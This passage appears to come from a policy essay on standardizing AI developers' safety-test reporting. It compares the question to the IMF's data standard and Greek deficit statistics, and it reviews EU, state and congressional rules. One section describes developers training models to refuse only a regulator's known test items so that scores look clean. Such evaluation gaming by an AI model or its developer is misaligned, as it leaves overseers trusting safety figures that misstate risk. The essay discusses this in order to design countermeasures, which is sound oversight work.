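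αᵢ covers permanent differences between countries, and ηₜ covers anything that affects every country in the same quarter, such as a worldwide panic. X stands for other economic conditions in the country. R is 0 before the country subscribes and 1 afterward, so λ is the estimated effect of subscribing. Spreads were about 15 percent lower one year after subscription to either scheme. A reduction of that size would lower a spread of 4 percentage points to 3.4. If the effect carried over to new bonds, a government would save $6 million a year on $1 billion of new borrowing.

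They also repeated the test with false subscription dates, each a year away from the real one. Spreads did not fall systematically around these dates, so a general downward trend probably doesn't explain the result. But a country could still have changed in ways that the economic data missed, for instance by appointing a finance minister whom investors trusted. With few subscriptions, a test can also easily miss a real difference between countries that join and those that don't. And both economists worked in the IMF's statistics department, which had an interest in a good result. The effect is plausible, but the evidence is not strong enough to attribute the full 15 percent to the standard.

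The IMF checks whether SDDS subscribers publish the data they promised on time, but it does not certify that the figures are accurate. Greece had subscribed years before 2009, and its deficit figures were still wrong.

An AI version of the SDDS could work the same way. Developers would promise to publish certain safety figures, with full metadata, within a set time after each release, and an outside body would list which ones had done so. But developers would probably have less incentive to comply. Bondholders lose money if a government defaults, so they have a reason to reward good data. A company that buys an AI model cares whether it leaks customer records, but most of the harm from a biological weapon made with the model's help would fall on people who aren't the developer's customers. Insurers might care more if the law made developers pay for such harm.

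Publishing safety figures could also lead funders to pay for fewer independent tests, if readers took developers' figures as sufficient. Choi and Hashimoto cite research on stock analysts in developing countries which found that public disclosure similarly led people to invest less in finding things out for themselves.

### Who decides what to publish

National statistical offices are part of the state, and many of their figures embarrass ministers, so countries give statisticians professional independence. Statisticians typically choose the methods, set release dates long in advance and publish the result whatever it is. Radermacher (2021), who headed Eurostat during the Greek crisis, quotes the European Statistics Code of Practice in *Standardisation and Statistics*. The Code lists professional independence first among its institutional principles, which also include a mandate to collect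 data and adequate resources. An EU advisory board added in 2009 that governments should appoint and dismiss chief statisticians by transparent procedures, separately from political mandates.

Legal independence doesn't always protect the people who exercise it. Andreas Georgiou, who took charge of Greece's new statistical office in 2010, sent Eurostat a figure for the 2009 deficit, and Eurostat accepted it. A Greek court later convicted him of breach of duty because he had not first asked his board to approve the figures.

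AI developers have no comparable separation. The same company writes the test, runs it, chooses the grader, decides whether the result is good enough and writes the system card. It can replace a test because the results are embarrassing or because the test has become too easy, and outsiders would have trouble telling which. Many of the staff who do this work are sincere and publish unflattering results, but that does not make them independent. The Greek statisticians may also have been sincere while their office depended on the ministry.

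In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, more than a dozen advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. They asked for safety standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits. The signatories campaign for regulation, so their judgment of the companies is not neutral, but their point about voluntary disclosure doesn't depend on anyone having lied, since even an honest developer will tend to publish more about the tests on which it did well.

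Radermacher proposes that a neutral institution issue quality certificates for statistical products, set the standards and check that they are met. He compares statistics without such coordination to a railway with several track widths, where each line may run well but no train can travel on all of them. Developers' private tests have a similar problem, because each may work well on its own but the results are hard to compare across developers.

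### What the rules require of test reports

Governments have begun to regulate how developers report on safety. A rule could specify a metric, such as one-shot attack success on a stated set of requests. It could also specify only the metadata fields and let developers choose the metric, or require only a description of risks.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Fixes a metric? | Fixes metadata fields? |
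|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | In use; a voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act | No | Yes, in reports to the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No, only topics |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | No | No, only topics |
| NIST's guidance on benchmark tests | Issued as a draft in January 2026; voluntary | No | Recommends them |
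| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress, in a revised version | No | Not itself, but the July text lets a regulator set report formats |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on December 3 | Left to a regulator and outside verifiers | Left to a regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Left to a regulator | Left to a regulator |

The EU code comes closest to a metadata standard. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The report must describe the tests and tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and how scores compare with human baselines. It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model fully elicited, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This covers much of what readers of system cards find missing, but the full report goes to regulators, and companies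 publish at most a summary. Two developers can also complete their reports correctly while using tests that measure different things. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

SB 53 focuses on what companies promise. It requires the largest developers to disclose their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. When those developers release a model, they must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A company could meet this last requirement with two paragraphs and no numbers. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives California a basis to act against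 the kind of misreporting that Greece practiced. The RAISE Act has similar transparency requirements, according to LawAI's comparison of both laws with a federal draft. Neither law requires developers to disclose how many attempts were used to calculate an attack success rate.

The draft from NIST, the US standards agency, covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests, but following it is voluntary. NIST also published a related report by an outside economist, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026). Lane lists comparable measurement among the goals of AI standards, but notes that relatively few projects in the main international committee on AI standards have dealt with measurement, and that there is no agreed way to find out whether a standard does any good. She suggests planning the evaluation while the standard is still being written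 and, where random assignment is impossible, finding a comparison group that the standard doesn't affect. The studies of the SDDS had to look for evidence of its effects years after it was written.

Congress had three serious proposals for regulating AI in early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before an advanced model is released. SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

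The original July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require testing without making the results comparable. The largest developers would need assessments from licensed independent verification organizations. Each organization would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods when it applied for a license, and the regulator would decide whether they were adequate. The regulator could therefore approve one verifier that uses one-shot rates and another that uses any-of-100 rates. The bill also defines acceptable risk as risk outweighed by the model's expected benefits, which gives verifiers no common numerical threshold.

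As a partial remedy, the same text would let the regulator prescribe formats for developers' publications and verifiers' reports, and would oblige it to set minimum requirements for assessments. The regulator could use these powers, without another act of Congress, to require that the number of attempts, the grader and the active safeguards be reported with every published rate.

SAFE would need a common metric more than the others because it would let CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, enforce limits on how fast companies' models grow in capability. Enforcing such a limit requires choosing a unit of capability and a way to link old tests to new ones. If a law had barred time horizons from doubling faster than every 100 days, METR's change of tasks in January 2026 would have put developers in violation without any change in their models. The change cut METR's estimate of the doubling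 time from 109 days to 89.

### Frozen measures, training to the test and help for attackers

People who oppose early standards worry that governments will make poor measures permanent. Official definitions can last for decades, while a safety test can become too easy for new AI models within months. Lane observes that AI standards often lag behind the technology already on the market. A law that required a particular jailbreak test in 2024 would now force developers to publish scores near 100 percent, too similar to distinguish one developer from another.

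This is a good argument against writing a test into a statute. It is a much weaker argument against standardizing metadata fields, because readers will need to know the number of attempts and the grader whatever the test is. A regulator can also give each metric an expiry date and require developers to run the old and new versions side by side for one generation of models. The U.S. House bill would require the regulator to revoke a verifier's license if technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete. That helps only if the regulator notices, and a verifier has little reason to report that its own methods are obsolete.

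Another objection is that publishing targets encourages developers to train to the test. A developer that knows which requests the regulator will use can teach its model to refuse those and little else. The reported score would be accurate, so an audit of the records would find nothing wrong. Statistical offices face a milder version of this problem, so they keep some details secret. For example, they publish the definition of inflation but not which shops their price collectors visit.

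AI testers can similarly publish the definition and a set of sample items while keeping the test items private. If they draw both sets at random from the same pool, the gap between the two scores reveals overfitting. Suppose a model has an attack success rate of 1 percent on 1,000 public items and 4 percent on 1,000 private ones. The 3-point gap has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The private items won't stay private if testers run them on the developer's own service, because the developer receives every request. Testers would need to retire items after use, or run the test on a system whose records the developer can't read.

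One objection to detailed reports is that they help attackers. If a company published attack success rates by language and type of request, criminals could pick the combination with the highest rate. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers could redact transparency reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, among other reasons. These grounds are so broad that a company could hide almost any unfavorable result.

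A narrower rule could separate the two kinds of information. Developers could always publish the number of attempts, the counting rule, the sample size and the date of the test, because these would help an attacker very little. Working attack prompts and the most dangerous requests would go only to the regulator or an independent institute, which would issue an attestation like STREAM's. Results for narrow categories are harder to classify because both the public and attackers could use them. A developer could publish those after fixing the weakness.

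### Voluntary, regulatory and independent models

A voluntary scheme is the quickest to start, because developers can agree on metadata fields without a new law. But the developers with the best results or the most staff would join first, so the average published figure would make the industry look better than it is. The scheme's organizers should therefore list every major developer, including those that publish nothing, so that readers can see whose figures are missing.

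Regulation can cover developers that choose not to take part, and it can penalize false figures. But different regulators may set different standards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that countries and US states still disagree on key definitions and scope. The three bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, which would preserve those protections but could require a developer to report the same test in several formats. Governments could reduce the burden by accepting a common set of fields and adding their own questions to it.

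An independent body could be a public institute or a private auditor. Unlike a private auditor, a public institute doesn't need the developer's business, but it may still keep its standards secret. In August 2026, five senators criticized the standards by which the government judges a model's national security risk as opaque (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A developer can pass a review under such standards without anyone being able to compare the result with a competitor's.

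Private auditors may be available sooner. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. An auditor hired by the developer can lose a client by being strict. To counter this, the U.S. House of Representatives bill would bar developers and the firms that audit their compliance each year from having a financial interest in each other, apart from payment for the audit. A licensed verifier would also lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act. The license rule is the stronger incentive, but it applies only after a verifier has approved a dangerous model.

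Supporters of private verifiers argue in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the government can't simply run the tests itself because the necessary tests don't exist yet. Competition among verifiers could well produce better tests, but the results won't be comparable unless somebody also makes all the verifiers run a shared set, as government institutes have done in their joint tests.

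The European deficit rules combine these roles, and AI regulators could copy the arrangement. National offices calculate the figures, the law fixes the definition, and Eurostat can inspect the underlying records. In Greece, the definition was in place for years before anyone had the power to inspect those records, and two rounds of false figures were accepted in that time. For AI, developers would keep running most tests, since they have the models and the staff. The law would require the metadata fields and give inspectors access to instance-level data. A public institute would define the common metrics and revise them on a published schedule, and auditors would regrade random samples.
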